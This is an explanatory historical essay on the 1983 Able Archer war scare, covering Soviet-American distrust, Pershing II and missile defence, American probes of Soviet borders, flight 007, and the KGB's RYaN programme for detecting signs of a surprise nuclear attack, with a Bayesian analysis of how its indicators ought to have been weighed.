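# The 1983 war scare: Able Archer and the failure of reassurance between Moscow and Washington

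## What had brought Moscow and Washington to such distrust by autumn 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the steps by which it would release nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet Union. Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchanged messages and decisions while few or no troops moved. Parts of the Soviet armed forces went on alert, but the exercise ended on schedule. In *Unfriendly Exchange*, the nuclear-weapons scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2026) finds the affair enigmatic because "in the end, nothing happened". Historians still dispute how dangerous it was. Many believe that Soviet officials suspected the exercise might be cover for an attack and considered striking first. Others, including Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argue that Soviet leaders never entertained either idea. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington group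 that gets government records declassified, found no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch but ample evidence that the risk of war through miscalculation had grown.

The Soviet Union led the opposing alliance, the Warsaw Pact, whose other members were communist states of Eastern Europe. Its Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, decided policy in secret. The Politburo's head from November 1982 was Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, for fifteen years. His kidneys were failing, and he spent the autumn of 1983 in hospital and died the following February. Ronald Reagan, the American president from January 1981, had long attacked détente, the easing of tension that both powers pursued in the 1970s through summits and arms treaties. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018), earlier presidents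 had treated the Cold War as a fact of life, but Reagan meant to transcend it.

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's forces or leaders before they can retaliate. Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. If Soviet leaders expect an American first strike, they have a reason to attack on early, doubtful warning. American leaders who know this then have a reason to fear a Soviet attack, even if nobody in Moscow wanted one a week earlier.

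Reassurance is the attempt to break that circle by convincing a rival, through words or acts, that one does not intend to attack. Statements of peaceful intent do little by themselves, because a government planning an attack would make them just as readily. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile plans would be unlikely to take, such as scrapping the missiles it would need for a surprise attack. A rational observer learns from an act only to the extent that a peaceful state would be more likely to take it than a hostile one.

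| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1979 | NATO decides to station Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and offers Moscow talks on such weapons. The Soviet army invades Afghanistan. |
| January 1981 | Reagan takes office. |
| February 1981 | American forces begin unannounced probes near Soviet borders. |
| May 1981 | Andropov tells a closed KGB meeting that Washington is preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet intelligence starts RYaN, a programme to watch for the signs. |
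| November 1981 | Talks on intermediate-range missiles open in Geneva. |
| December 1981 | Poland's communist government imposes martial law. |
| 10 November 1982 | The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev dies. Andropov succeeds him. |
| 8 March 1983 | Reagan calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire". |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the missile-defence plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. |
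| April–May 1983 | The US Pacific Fleet exercises off the Soviet Far East. |
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing 269 people. |
| 26 September 1983 | The Soviet warning system falsely reports American missile launches. |
| 25 October 1983 | American troops invade Grenada. |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer 83. |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the Geneva missile talks. |

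### The end of détente, seen from both capitals

The 1970s had gone well for Soviet leaders. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph by Benjamin Fischer that the CIA published in 1997, describes Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's boast that no question of any significance could be decided without the Soviet Union. Marxist theorists taught that the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of military, economic and social power, was shifting toward Moscow by historical law. But in early 1981 the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. The army was stuck in Afghanistan, Cuba was draining Soviet funds, and American-backed rebels were wearing down friendly governments in Angola and Nicaragua. American voters, tired of détente, were supporting the largest peacetime military build-up in their history.

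Both that build-up and the alarm began under Reagan's predecessor, Jimmy Carter. In February 1980, eleven months before Reagan took office, the East German spy chief Markus Wolf found Andropov more sombre than ever. Andropov talked of a real threat of nuclear war, and cited Carter and his advisers as saying that a first strike could be justified in some circumstances. Reagan came to personify this fear, but it predated him, so his rhetoric cannot be the whole explanation.

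The same decade looked different from Washington. Reagan gave the American view on television on 23 March 1983, in his *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983). He told viewers that the United States had introduced its last new intercontinental missile in 1969, and that the Soviet Union had since built five new classes of them. Since 1974 Soviet factories had produced 54,000 armoured vehicles to America's 11,200. As evidence that Moscow might use this power, Reagan pointed to Afghanistan, and to Poland, where Soviet power had intimidated a whole people. His most serious claim was that Soviet missiles had become accurate and powerful enough to destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground. He was in effect telling Americans that the Soviet Union was acquiring the means for a first strike, and in the same year Andropov told Russians that the United States was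 doing so.

NATO worried most about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that carried three warheads and could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the United States. West Europeans therefore had to wonder whether an American president would risk American cities to answer an attack on theirs. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, wanted American missiles on European soil as a counterweight. Reagan put the Soviet lead in land-based intermediate-range warheads at "1,300 to nothing" and offered to cancel the American deployment if Moscow dismantled its own missiles.

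The score was correct for the category he had chosen, but it left out American nuclear bombers based in Europe, submarine missiles and the British and French arsenals, all of which Soviet negotiators wanted to count. By their count, a rough balance already existed. CSIS's *Pershing 2* quotes the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, warning that the new American missiles would upset this "approximate equilibrium" in the West's favour. Each government could sincerely describe its own missiles as an effort to catch up.

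Small inaccuracies added to the distrust. Reagan accused Moscow of breaking its promised freeze on SS-20 deployments. According to Fischer, the charge was technically wrong because the freeze did not cover launchers already under construction. The mistake was understandable, since Soviet officials had worded the promise to suggest that all deployments would stop at once. Andropov responded by calling the president insane and a liar, the first personal attack by a top Soviet leader on an American president in many years.

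### Two speeches in March

Reagan's "Evil Empire" speech, given to the National Association of Evangelicals in Florida on 8 March 1983, is mostly about abortion, school prayer and parents' rights. The Soviet passage comes near the end, where Reagan argued against the nuclear freeze, a popular proposal that both powers stop adding weapons. He urged the clergy not to treat the two sides as equally at fault or ignore "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". He also called the Soviet rulers "the focus of evil in the modern world". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that nobody outside the White House, not even Secretary of State George Shultz, had been able to review the text beforehand.

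Far fewer people remember that Reagan promised in the same speech to do everything he could to persuade Soviet leaders "of our peaceful intent". As evidence, he pointed out that the West had not used its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to take territory. This was more convincing than a bare promise, because a predatory state would have behaved differently. But that restraint was nearly forty years old and had been shown by another generation of leaders, and Reagan cited it a few paragraphs away from a call to resist evil. Two weeks later he assured television viewers that the United States "does not start fights", but any American president would have said so, whatever he was planning.

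Reagan ended the television address with a surprise call for research into intercepting missiles in flight. He asked whether free people might be safer if they could do this instead of threatening revenge. *The Star Wars Speech* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) highlights his hope of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The two powers had renounced nationwide missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Most of Reagan's cabinet had not known the announcement was coming.

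Andropov replied to the American missile defence plan four days later, against the advice of aides who wanted him to stay calm. He called it a "bid to disarm the Soviet Union" and accused Washington of inventing new ways to unleash a nuclear war and win it. He also cited numbers and capabilities of American nuclear weapons, which Soviet leaders had never done before in the mass media. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes Fischer as saying that the first speech that March infuriated the Kremlin and missile defence scared it.

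### How the American weapons could look like a first strike

The proposed American missile shield could alarm Moscow because of what else the United States was building. Each programme had its own official purpose, but a Soviet planner whose job was to assume the worst could see them as parts of one plan of attack.

Accuracy came first. Soviet land-based missiles stood in concrete silos, and Soviet leaders would have run a war from buried bunkers. Only a very close explosion destroys such targets. Engineers use a rule of thumb for a warhead's power against them:

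$$K=\frac{Y^{2/3}}{CEP^{2}}$$

Here *Y* is the explosive yield and *CEP*, the "circular error probable", is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving the miss distance multiplies *K* by four. Getting the same gain from yield alone would take a warhead eight times as powerful. Two American missiles under development were expected to have the necessary precision, the land-based MX, with ten warheads, and the submarine-launched Trident D-5. The D-5 was the bigger change because earlier submarine missiles could wreck cities and airfields but were too inaccurate to threaten silos, and a submarine can fire from much closer than a missile field in Wyoming.

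Pershing II, a ballistic missile due to be based in West Germany, also threatened to cut Soviet warning time sharply. A missile from the American interior needs about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. The KGB told its foreign stations in February 1983 that this left roughly 20 minutes to react once Soviet officers had worked out where the missiles were heading. The KGB calculated Pershing II's flying time at four to six minutes. Yurii Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defences, called the new weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple", as Miles recounts.

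American and Soviet figures differed, both on time and on range:

| | Soviet figure or claim | American figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4–6 minutes' flight to distant targets in the Soviet Union | 8–10 minutes between detection at the Polish–Soviet border and impact |
| Range | 2,500 km, enough to reach Moscow | 1,800 km, enough for the western Soviet Union only |

The American figures come from the CIA's *Answer on Pershing II*, a memorandum that the head of the agency's arms control staff wrote on 30 December 1982. Moscow lies some 2,000 kilometres from the German bases, slightly beyond the missile's official range. But the Soviet claim of a longer range had some basis, because the missile's own contractor had originally said that it might fly 2,500 kilometres, and the CIA knew that the Soviets had noticed. With the government's survival at stake, a Soviet general could hardly assume that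 the contractor had exaggerated.

The evidence on flight time is mixed. Fischer notes that Western estimates also used four to six minutes, but simple ballistics suggests a longer time. If one ignores the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, a missile on its most efficient arc covers a range *R* in $t=\sqrt{2R/g}$, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, or about ten minutes for 1,800 kilometres. A flatter path to a nearer target would be quicker. The difference had little practical importance, because the CIA's author considered even eight to ten minutes "essentially" useless as warning of a nuclear attack.

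He also suspected that Soviet complaints about Pershing II's range and flight time partly concealed a third worry, the missile's accuracy. Its manoeuvring warhead could destroy buried command centres, missile silos and stores of nuclear warheads. Decades of investment in bunkers would have been wasted, and the Soviet Union might never have ordered retaliation if it had lost its leaders in the first minutes of an attack.

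The shield would have dealt with the Soviet warheads that survived a first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence can stop four warheads in five. Against a full attack of 7,000, it lets 1,400 through, enough to destroy the United States. If a first strike has already cut the Soviet force to 300, the same defence lets through 60, and possibly fewer, since the surviving warheads would arrive in disorder. Sixty would still be a catastrophe, but a reckless leader might accept it. A leaky shield is therefore nearly worthless to a country that waits to be attacked, but far more useful to one that strikes first. Reagan granted in the address itself that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like an aggressive policy.

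The Soviet view of the American threat was seriously inaccurate in 1983. The MX made its first test flight that June and entered service in 1986, the D-5 followed in 1990, and Reagan's plan for a missile shield never produced a working one. NATO intended to deploy 108 Pershing IIs with one warhead each. They could have struck the Soviet command system but could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had about 1,400 missile silos and submarines at sea that would have survived. Soviet missiles could reach West Germany just as fast as the Pershings could reach the Soviet Union, though Fischer remarks that this got little attention in Western debates.

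An informed Soviet planner had reason to fear both the trend and the way a war might begin. According to the CIA's account, Soviet planners had for twenty years been able to imagine a nuclear war in Central Europe that spared Soviet soil, at least at the start. Pershing II removed that sanctuary. If they also considered the MX and Carter's 1980 directive, which put more weight on Soviet command posts as targets, they might "conjure a vision of crippling U.S. first strike" at the opening of a European conflict. Pershing II also gave each side a reason to act quickly. The launchers stood in exposed positions that a Soviet advance could overrun, so NATO might have had to use them early or lose them, and Soviet commanders had strong reason to destroy them before NATO could fire them.

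For some Soviet officers, missile defence also represented a wider American lead in technology. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, publicly compared the United States to Nazi Germany, but he privately told an American journalist that the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American arms "for a generation or two". He said that small children in America played with computers, while the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have one in every office. He thought catching up would take an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

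### Probing the Soviet border

American forces were also demonstrating what their existing weapons could do. In mid-February 1981, weeks after Reagan's inauguration, American aircraft began probing the edges of Soviet territory, and ships later did the same. Fischer, drawing on published accounts and former officials, describes bombers flying over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on, and fighter-bombers testing the Asian and European borders. At peak times there were several flights a week, at irregular intervals, and then none for weeks. William Schneider, a former State Department official who read the classified reports afterwards, said "it really got to them" when squadrons flew straight at Soviet airspace and peeled away at the last minute.

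The first probes were meant to deter Moscow from sending troops into Poland against the Solidarity trade union movement. More broadly, the programme was meant to keep Soviet commanders uncertain and to find gaps in their warning system. Only a small circle in the White House and the Pentagon knew of it. Fred Iklé, then an under-secretary of defense, remembered that "nothing was written down". The operation was close to the opposite of reassurance, because it worked only so long as the Soviets could not tell a drill from an attack.

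In August and September 1981 a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships, led by the carrier *Eisenhower*, passed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain without the Soviet navy detecting it. The crews kept radio silence, jammed radars, sent false signals and eluded a satellite that Moscow had launched to find them. Carrier fighters then rehearsed an attack on Soviet reconnaissance planes that were refuelling in the air. Four of the ships sailed on around the top of Norway and spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, the home of the Soviet Northern Fleet. The fleet stayed in international waters, according to Fischer, who corrects accounts that place these four ships in Soviet waters.

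In April and May 1983 the US Pacific Fleet held its largest exercises yet in the north-west Pacific, with forty ships and three carrier groups. It came within 720 kilometres of Kamchatka, the peninsula where the Soviet navy had its only base with direct access to the open ocean. American submarines and submarine-hunting aircraft practised in the protected areas where Moscow hid the missile submarines it would have relied on to retaliate after a first strike. Planes from the carriers *Midway* and *Enterprise* made a mock bombing run over a military installation on Zelenny, a small Soviet-held island in the Kuril chain. Moscow protested that American aircraft had flown 32 kilometres into its airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes.

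The sources disagree about when these flights took place, which matters for what came later. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, a collection of declassified documents, places a 20-mile incursion by navy aircraft after the destruction of flight 007 in September. Fischer places it in the spring and cites a researcher who dated the run over Zelenny to 6 April. The spring date is more convincing because it comes with a named exercise and a specific day.

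The United States had reasons for probing Soviet defences. Soviet exercises had grown larger and more menacing, and American planes had probed Soviet radar in much the same way in the 1950s and 1960s. The navy also wanted to know whether Moscow was reading its coded messages, which it was, thanks to a spy named John Walker. The chief of naval operations told Congress that the Soviets on Kamchatka were "as naked as a jaybird", and that they knew it. He meant this as good news, but to a government that already feared surprise attack, it was proof that an enemy fleet could arrive unseen.

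### The memory of 1941

The men who ran the Soviet Union had lived through a surprise attack. On 22 June 1941 Germany launched Operation Barbarossa, invading the country despite a non-aggression pact, and some 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war that followed. Ustinov had become Stalin's armaments commissar that June.

Fischer describes the disaster as a failure of analysis, because detailed and timely reports reached the Kremlin and Stalin explained them away. He assumed that Hitler would issue an ultimatum first and would not fight on two fronts at once. He also distrusted secret agents and intercepted messages, because an enemy could plant them, and told his services to look for indirect signs that nobody could fake. His chief of military intelligence therefore tracked the price of mutton in occupied Europe, reasoning that an army bound for a Russian winter would need sheepskin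 coats and that the slaughter would flood the market with meat. Hitler expected to win by autumn and made no preparations for winter, so the sign was worthless.

Stalin's successors seem to have concluded from the German invasion of 1941 that it is safer to assume the worst. Stalin went wrong by forcing the evidence into a comfortable theory, but an analyst can just as easily force it into a frightening one. Still, one can see why Stalin's error seemed unforgivable to them. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked closely with the KGB told the CIA that his Soviet counterparts were obsessed with the parallel between 1941 and 1983, and Jones quotes his impression that the feeling was "almost visceral, not intellectual". Age may explain why some younger KGB officers discounted a danger that their chiefs took so seriously. Fischer thinks, though he admits he cannot prove it, that Andropov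 may have ordered the RYaN warning programme so that nobody could again blame Soviet intelligence, as Stalin had in 1941.

### Flight 007 and the last weeks of talks

Before dawn on 1 September 1983, a Soviet Su-15 fighter fired two missiles at Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul. The airliner had strayed over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. All 269 people on board died.

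The spring exercise contributed to this. After the American overflights, the Soviet command had kept its Far East air defences on alert for months and had reprimanded, transferred or dismissed several senior officers. The officers on duty that night knew they could be punished for letting an intruder escape. They had tracked the aircraft for more than an hour, and it was about to leave Soviet airspace again. Fischer judges that the local commander made a serious but honest mistake.

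Reagan called the Soviet shooting down of the airliner "an act of barbarism", and his administration accused Moscow of deliberate mass murder. Air force intelligence doubted this at the time, and American intelligence as a whole later concluded that the Soviets probably had not known they were firing at a civilian airliner. The official American position never changed. Reagan used the incident to win votes in Congress for his military budget and the MX. Moscow said nothing for five days, then claimed that the plane had been spying, and sent Ogarkov to defend the shooting for two hours on live television.

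Soviet officials said much the same to each other in private, which suggests that this was more than a cover story, although Ogarkov's performance was certainly misleading. According to the East German record that Miles found, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that everything had pointed to a reconnaissance flight and that Soviet forces would have spared the plane if they had recognised it as an airliner. A secret memorandum from the Defence Ministry and the KGB told the Politburo that American special services had staged the flight, either to study Soviet air defences or, if the plane was lost, to discredit the Soviet Union. This was false, but the ministry and the KGB apparently believed it, and Washington's campaign at the United Nations then looked to them like the second half of the plot.

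On 29 September Andropov issued a formal declaration saying that if anyone had illusions that the Reagan administration might change for the better, recent events had "dispelled them completely". Dobrynin thought "completely" was the important word, because the Politburo had agreed that it could not do business with Reagan. He wrote that both sides "went slightly crazy".

Four weeks later, on 25 October, American troops landed on Grenada, a Caribbean island of about 110,000 people where hardline communists had just overthrown and killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. Reagan described the invasion as a rescue of roughly 1,000 medical students. In his March address, he had shown Americans an aerial photograph of the island's new runway as proof of Soviet and Cuban ambitions. Miles finds that many officials in the East now questioned their assumptions about American restraint. Gromyko asked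 sarcastically whether the United States meant to bring its way of life to the entire world.

The missiles for West Germany were now almost due. Soviet leaders had promised their Warsaw Pact allies that they would prevent the deployment, and had spent years on propaganda aimed at West European opinion. Huge crowds marched against the missiles, and much of the European left blamed Washington for the arms race, although, as Air & Space Forces Magazine points out, the United States had acted in response to European concerns. The West German parliament approved the deployment anyway. On 23 November, twelve days after the end of Able Archer 83, the first Pershing IIs arrived and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks. Negotiations did not resume until 1985.

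## How did the Soviet warning programme RYaN look for signs of attack?

RYaN was the Soviet-led intelligence programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The name is an acronym of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and some documents use VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". The programme was meant to extend Soviet warning from minutes to days. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimated that Soviet radars had once given about 13 minutes' notice of missiles from the American interior. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983, but Pershing II missiles threatened to erase this gain. But a government has to decide on an attack and prepare it before launching any missiles, and the KGB hoped that its officers abroad would notice signs of this.

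### From a speech in Moscow to orders abroad

The demand for RYaN came from the political leadership. In late 1980 Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, reportedly said in a secret speech that the party had told its intelligence services not to "overlook the possibility of a US missile attack on our country". Andropov, then KGB chairman, proposed RYaN to KGB officers on 25 March 1981. The National Security Archive, which published his speech from the Ukrainian KGB archive, notes that he had no evidence that NATO intended a first strike. At a larger conference in May he made strategic military intelligence the KGB's first priority. The KGB had always reported on American political intentions, but nobody had previously ordered it to collect this kind of military information. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, took on the same task.

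Andropov gave a special KGB institute only until November 1981 to define the task, draw up a plan and prepare the first requirements for stations abroad, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers in the field later blamed the deadline for poorly conceived requirements. Andropov also lobbied the Czechoslovak intelligence service, and went to Prague to complain about its response. The Czechoslovak interior minister, Jaromír Obzina, then told his own Politburo in an emotional speech that an American surprise attack would come sooner or later. In May 1982 the heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services drew up recommendations for working together on early warning, and Miles thinks this meeting may have been RYaN's official start.

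The sources disagree about when the KGB sent its stations formal orders. The board reports that stations in the United States received them in 1982 and those in Western Europe got a shorter version within a month. Miles says the first directives went out in February 1983, and only to some stations. Some officers were already on the lookout in November 1982. When Brezhnev died that month, Soviet intelligence put its stations in at least two missions abroad on alert, and their officers watched American installations until the funeral five days later. The board infers that Moscow feared the United States would try to exploit the change of leader.

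The best-known order is a telegram of February 1983, in which KGB headquarters made the search for NATO attack preparations a permanent duty of its London station. According to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, headquarters addressed each station chief by name and marked the directive "strictly personal". It came with seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find out where officials might shelter, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, the places where they would make it, and the heads of churches and banks.

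Headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself. It thought one of the stages in between was probably NATO's "nuclear consultations", which the alliance rehearsed in its exercises.

This telegram comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published it in 1991, but they reproduced only the first page in Russian and the rest in English translation. Other evidence broadly supports it. The KGB's annual report for 1982, for instance, named the danger of a thermonuclear attack as a subject of "primary attention", and Czechoslovak and Bulgarian files describe similar work.

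### What officers were told to watch

Moscow later gave its East German allies a much longer list, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). The list dates from the year after Able Archer 83, so it is a better guide to how the KGB reasoned than to what a particular officer had been told in 1983.

The KGB built its list of signs by breaking broad tasks into specific observations. Its first political task was to discover whether American leaders were preparing a decision to attack. Such preparations might create extra work in the government departments concerned. The KGB therefore listed signs of extra work that an officer without access to cabinet papers could see from the street, such as large numbers of employees working in the evening or on Sundays, and more cars than usual near administrative buildings.

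The table gives some of the KGB's indicators in each of its four groups, with an innocent cause added for comparison.

| Group | Signs on the KGB's list | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Political and military | A crowded White House car park; officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls at the same time; former presidents arriving in Washington; the National Archives securing important papers; mass flights of troops to Europe | A budget crisis, a state funeral, an annual exercise |
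| Intelligence services | Embassies destroying documents; closer surveillance of Soviet citizens; new travel limits for Soviet diplomats | A spy scandal |
| Civil defence | Blood drives on radio and television; vaccination in factories; the largest museums closing | An epidemic, building repairs |
| Economic | Large banks moving assets to Switzerland; mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat | Currency worries, a drought |

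The board describes similar requirements in the early 1980s, when Moscow wanted reports on the flow of money and gold on Wall Street and on the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. Presumably it expected rich Americans to hear of a coming war and save their valuables.

The items on the 1984 list that would have been strong evidence of an attack were also the hardest to observe. They included an order to launch missiles, a coded NATO request for permission to use nuclear weapons, and the loading of bombs onto aircraft that did not normally stand on alert. A KGB officer in a parked car could mostly see things that happen in any capital for many reasons.

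The interest in slaughtered livestock resembles the attention to mutton prices in 1941 and has the same weakness, since an American president could have attacked without stockpiling meat. A KGB general, Lev Shapkin, made a related point when he visited East Berlin in August 1984. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), written for East Germany's security ministry, records the talks. Shapkin explained that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off every measure on the list. He wanted to keep only the signs without which a surprise attack was impossible.

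Military exercises caused particular trouble because an officer who saw one could cite the KGB's list of signs either for ignoring it or for raising the alarm. In one entry the KGB sensibly told officers to look for unusual activity on NATO staffs that was unrelated to a large command exercise. In another it listed extensive exercises by American strategic forces as a sign of attack. It also warned that NATO might keep troops ready "under the pretext to conduct exercises".

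### How the reports reached Moscow

The February 1983 directive required a report every two weeks, even from stations that had found nothing. According to the board, the KGB had never before asked its stations to do this. By August 1984 it wanted monthly reports from selected officers under official cover, plus immediate ones in urgent cases. These went straight to the head of foreign intelligence, with a copy to the unit that directed the officer. Wolf noted that the officers received about five pages of explanation and one or two tasks in each field, but not the list of indicators. The KGB wanted to keep the list secret and to avoid "boilerplate language". It had apparently realised that people who receive a list of alarming signs tend to repeat it in their reports.

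Gordievsky recalled, in a passage that Miles quotes, that stations "were required to report alarming information even if they themselves were skeptical of it". None of the political officers who worked on RYaN in London believed that an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and they thought their own station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters. An officer risked little by passing on a false rumour, but holding back a true sign of war would have been a disastrous mistake, so the station sent rumours to Moscow without its officers' doubts.

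Moscow's own alarm made this worse. The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. Part of the trouble is that more frequent checks find more suspicious signs, even when nothing has changed. Suppose a ministry's staff work late one night in five all year. An officer who drives past twice a month will see lit windows about five times a year. If Moscow grows worried and sends him past every night, he will see them about 73 times.

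Spying for RYaN could itself produce the signs of attack that the KGB was looking for. Fischer finds that the KGB abandoned caution and proper tradecraft in collecting this intelligence. The FBI noticed that Soviet officers were seeking more American military plans from 1982. Conspicuous spying usually leads the host country to follow foreign officials more closely and expel some of them, and the KGB's list counted both reactions as signs of a coming attack.

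### When ten signs are really one

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a set of indicators ought to count. It is simplest in terms of odds. If *A* means that an attack is coming and *E* is some piece of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \text{not }A)}$$

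The odds of an attack after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence before an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in peace. A full car park that is equally common in both cases has a ratio of one, so it doesn't change the odds, even if it looks suspicious.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 999, or one chance in a thousand, that an attack is coming. Reports of ten indicators then arrive, each of them three times as likely before an attack as in peace. If the ten are independent, meaning that in peace or before an attack one of them makes the others no more likely, the analyst may multiply their ratios:

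$$\frac{1}{999}\times 3^{10}=\frac{59{,}049}{999}\approx\frac{59}{1}$$

Ten weak signs have raised a remote possibility to a probability of about 98 per cent, and a leader who believed that figure might well order his forces to strike first.

Suppose that a large exercise caused all ten reports. Staffs move to their wartime headquarters, extra officers report for duty, radio traffic changes and transport aircraft bring troops from America. Each of these signs is on the KGB's list, and each is nearly certain once the exercise has begun, so the analyst has learned only that an exercise is under way. If this counts as a single sign with a ratio of three, the odds become 3 to 999, or about 0.3 per cent. If the ten reports had three separate causes, the odds would be 27 to 999, or 2.6 per cent. The reports are the same in every case, so the odds differ only because of the assumption about how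 the reports are connected.

The example resembles what Soviet intelligence faced in 1983. Jones finds that features of NATO's autumn exercises matched official Soviet indicators, including a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers and the transfer of command to an alternate headquarters. A ratio of three may even be too high for such an exercise. NATO held Able Archer every year, so an exercise in November was almost certain in peacetime and was not in itself evidence of attack. An analyst could learn much only from departures from the usual pattern, and only if an attacker was more likely to make them than a NATO planner who wanted a better exercise.

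The same rule shows why requiring stations to send alarming reports is harmful. If stations send them as readily in peacetime as they would before a war, the likelihood ratio of such a report falls towards one, and more reports add almost no information about whether an attack is coming.

The absence of a warning sign can be informative. If a sign appears before 60 per cent of attacks and in 20 per cent of ordinary weeks, it is absent before 40 per cent of attacks and in 80 per cent of ordinary weeks. When an officer looks for it and does not find it, headquarters therefore has reason to halve the odds of an attack. The fortnightly reports of nothing new could have been among the most useful that RYaN produced, provided that somebody in Moscow gave them weight.

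In 1984, Wolf recorded Shapkin's warning against being deceived by the large number of enemy measures and of indicators that hinted at them. But by then the KGB had been collecting such indicators for well over a year.

### What the computers could do in 1983

The KGB hoped that computers would help it judge the threat. A computer model of the balance of power was reportedly in use by 1979, but a system for weighing reports from abroad was still at the research stage in 1983. Accounts of RYaN often treat the two as one.

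The balance-of-power model is known mainly from the board, which drew on secret sources. KGB specialists developed it in the mid-1970s. They filled it with 40,000 weighted items about military, political and economic strength, chosen from the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered fresh data, and the state planning agency supplied classified figures on the Soviet economy. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it:

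| Soviet score | What the KGB took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; the KGB would tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo reportedly received the results every month. The board suspected that they impressed Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, but could not establish how far they influenced decisions. A passage that American censors have partly blacked out mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the model's figure falling below 40, but the board found no sign that Soviet commanders had tied the model to any operational plan.

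Even a perfectly accurate score could have shown only whether the United States was strong enough to be tempted to attack, not whether anyone in Washington was preparing to do so. To infer danger from the score, the KGB assumed that a decisively superior United States might be inclined to strike. American restraint in the 1940s, which Reagan had cited in his "Evil Empire" speech, was evidence against that assumption.

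*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the model's data as including indicators that agents reported from abroad, which would mean that a single machine did both tasks. But the board admitted that it did not know the individual items, and the East German records suggest that no computer could yet process such reports.

Miles uses those records to argue that RYaN in 1983 was "little more than a fledgling research and development project". Drawing on East German and Czechoslovak archives, he finds that Warsaw Pact officials saw it mainly as a long scientific investigation into using computers in intelligence. The KGB housed it in a research institute, and until early 1985 officials regularly called it a "problem" to solve rather than an "operation" to carry out. When Mielke, the East German security minister, saw a catalogue of criteria in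 1983, he complained that it was too narrow. In early October, about a month before Able Archer 83, Kryuchkov told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

Miles writes that the Warsaw Pact services settled the final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the Wilson Center's edition of Stasi and KGB papers, dates a catalogue of 292 indicators to 1984 or 1985. The earlier date may refer to a draft and the later one to its final approval. Both fall after Able Archer 83.

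Wolf's note also supports Miles on the state of the organisation. The KGB set up a central division for RYaN only in July 1984. It had set aside 300 posts for the whole programme, 50 of them in this division, and was planning a duty desk with two people on every shift. The names of the sections were provisional because the KGB was still thinking the matter through. It wanted technology that could transmit and evaluate reports in real time, and had revised its research and purchasing plans to get it.

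The evidence fits together if one separates the parts of the programme:

| Part of RYaN | State in autumn 1983 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from stations abroad | Working | President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board; Unredacted |
| Model of the balance of power | Reportedly in use since 1979 | President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board |
| Agreed list of indicators | Still in dispute | Miles |
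| Computer system for weighing indicators | Under research | Miles; Wolf |
| Central division with a round-the-clock desk | Not yet created | Wolf |

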